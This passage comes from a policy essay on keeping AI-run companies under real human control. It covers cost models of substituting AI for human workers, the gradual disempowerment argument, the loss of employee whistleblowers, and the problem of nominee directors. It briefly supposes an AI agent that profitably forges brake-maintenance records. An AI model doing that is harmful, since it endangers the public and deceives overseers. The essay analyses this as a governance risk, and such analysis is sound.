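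"Poorly controlled" can also mean two things. An agent that misprices deliveries is outside its owner's control, and the owner will pay to fix it. An agent that profitably forges brake records may be doing what its owner rewards, though the public would call it out of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for mispriced deliveries but weak for forged records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It’s a Market in Need of Disclosure* accepts that AI is a normal technology but argues that the danger comes from competition for profit and market share. It calls for companies to disclose more about their AI risks, which would help investors penalise practices they cannot now see.

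*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows the same gap in a model of a company's costs. The company gives each task to the human or AI agent with the lowest cost, including an allowance for risk. For an AI agent, the allowance covers errors, rule breaches and reputational damage, weighted by the company's own exposure. Suppose a human maintenance planner costs $70,000 including risk, while an AI agent costs $20,000 to run plus a $55,000 risk allowance. The human keeps the job because the agent's total is $75,000. If the allowance falls to $45,000, the agent becomes cheaper. The company would then choose the agent whether the allowance fell because the agent had become safer or because a new liability shield protected the company.

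In the basic version of the model, the whole task then moves to the AI at once, because the company has no reason to keep paying a more expensive human to do part of it. Human review could therefore disappear abruptly after years in which it seemed secure. A rule reserving a minimum share of the work for people would prevent this. Banerjee and colleagues derive these results from assumptions rather than data from real companies, and they leave out what a company might spend on monitoring.

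In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes poses a question to bring out what each side believes. He observes that some people expect AI systems to remain tools, either inevitably or with the help of ordinary regulation, while others think keeping them as tools would be an unprecedented challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is much easier to hold if companies are still run by people who want control and know how to use it.

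### Workers who can refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to remove human overseers, because companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage against companies that give AI systems more authority. More broadly, they argue that economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Citizens influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott, and also without trying, because institutions have always needed their labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this unintended influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

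In a courier company staffed by people, a mechanic can refuse to certify worn brakes, a driver can refuse to take out the van, and a clerk can telephone a journalist. They can all act as a check on the manager, although the owner did not plan for them to do so. In a study of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, employees brought about 17 per cent of the cases to light, compared with about 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator. The study could count only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, but it suggests that an owner who replaces the clerk with software also loses someone who might have reported fraud.

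AI agents can refuse too, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiment. But thirty copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly make the same choice, unlike thirty drivers, who each decide separately. An owner who dislikes that choice can look for a model that chooses differently. Whether AI agents refuse therefore depends on what developers build and what owners buy, and both may have a commercial interest in obedience.

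If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the other consequences will weaken too. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so customers can discipline companies largely because companies pay them to work. If AI replaced most human work, people would have less money to reward a careful courier. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen when citizens asked for stricter liability. People might still live comfortably on income from shares or state benefits, but lose their influence over what the economy produces.

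In his reply to Harari, published by Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación, President Milei takes the opposite view. He calls competition "a supremely humbling experience" for companies, and expects AI to make it easier for new ones to enter a market. He worries more about states, because they alone hold a monopoly of power. His point about competition is fair for a courier with many rivals and human customers, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about what happens when the customers are also AI-run. Competition would still discipline companies with such customers, but it would make them serve whoever had the money.

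Nobody knows how far or how fast this process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The share of American income that goes to workers has also stayed stable for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the harder ones, whereas AI could replace human thought in almost all tasks. This is a reason not to rely on refusal as a safeguard in an AI-run company, whatever happens to society as a whole.

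### A named human with real control

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) propose using the law to keep people in charge. They would require every company to have a human with real control, and they want courts to be able to read how AI systems reached their decisions. They are concerned with more than compensating victims. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) points out that companies have gained many of the rights of persons over several centuries, including a right to spend money on American elections. An AI system that ran a company could exercise all of these rights without becoming a legal person. Bans on AI personhood, which at least four American states had by 2026, would not prevent this.

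The rule has support from legal theory and the public. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026), argues that no person or autonomous thing should operate a business without being subject to duty and accountability. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77 per cent of registered American voters said that AI should always be a tool controlled by humans. Agreeing on the rule is easier than making it effective, because a company can comply by finding someone to sign a form.

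People have long served as company directors in name only. In the 1990s the residents of Sark, a Channel Island with fewer than 600 inhabitants, held about 15,000 company directorships, according to a review commissioned by the British government. A few held well over a thousand each. With AI, even people involved in the business could hold their positions in name only. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional account of the future, describes a world where the law still requires company officers to be human, but they leave much or all of their work to AI systems.

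Heavier penalties alone will not ensure real supervision. Imagine a woman who acts as the named human for 500 AI-run companies, charging each $2,000 a year. Each company has a one in a thousand chance per year of an offence that would cost her $500,000. Her expected loss is $500 per company, so she expects to make $1,500 on each. If the law raised the penalty to $2.5 million, her expected loss would rise to $2,500, and she could keep the same profit by raising her fee to $4,000. Owners would probably pay it, since a real supervisor would cost them many times as much. The companies would be no safer, because if she works 2,000 hours a year, she still has only four hours for each.

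Limiting her to five companies would give her 400 hours a year for each, which is enough to examine the postponed services and suspend the agent if she finds something wrong. Her work could then reduce the chance of an offence, but she would have little reason to do it without a heavier penalty. The penalty alone would not be enough, because without the limit she has no time to prevent harm.

The law also needs to identify the person who has control, even if someone else is named on the form. Australian law offers a model. Blycha and colleagues explain that anyone who participates in a corporation's decisions or can significantly affect its financial standing counts as an officer. Under a similar definition, a court could look past the nominee to the owner who chose the agent, set its budget and could have switched it off, so an owner would gain little by hiring someone to take the blame.

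Arbel and colleagues object to punishing people for harm that nobody could have prevented, and that objection still applies. The company should pay for such harm, through compulsory insurance if it has few assets. The named person should answer only for failing to take steps she could have taken, much as a senior manager at a British bank does.

Real control is expensive, at $20,000 a year for 400 hours at $50 an hour. The delivery company could afford that more easily than it could afford the brake programme. A small AI-run company that translates menus could not afford it and hardly needs it, because it loses customers within days of a bad translation. Even at the delivery company, the supervisor would waste her time checking prices, which the company will correct from the evening accounts. She would do more good in the depot, checking the ventilation and comparing the brake records with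 the brakes.
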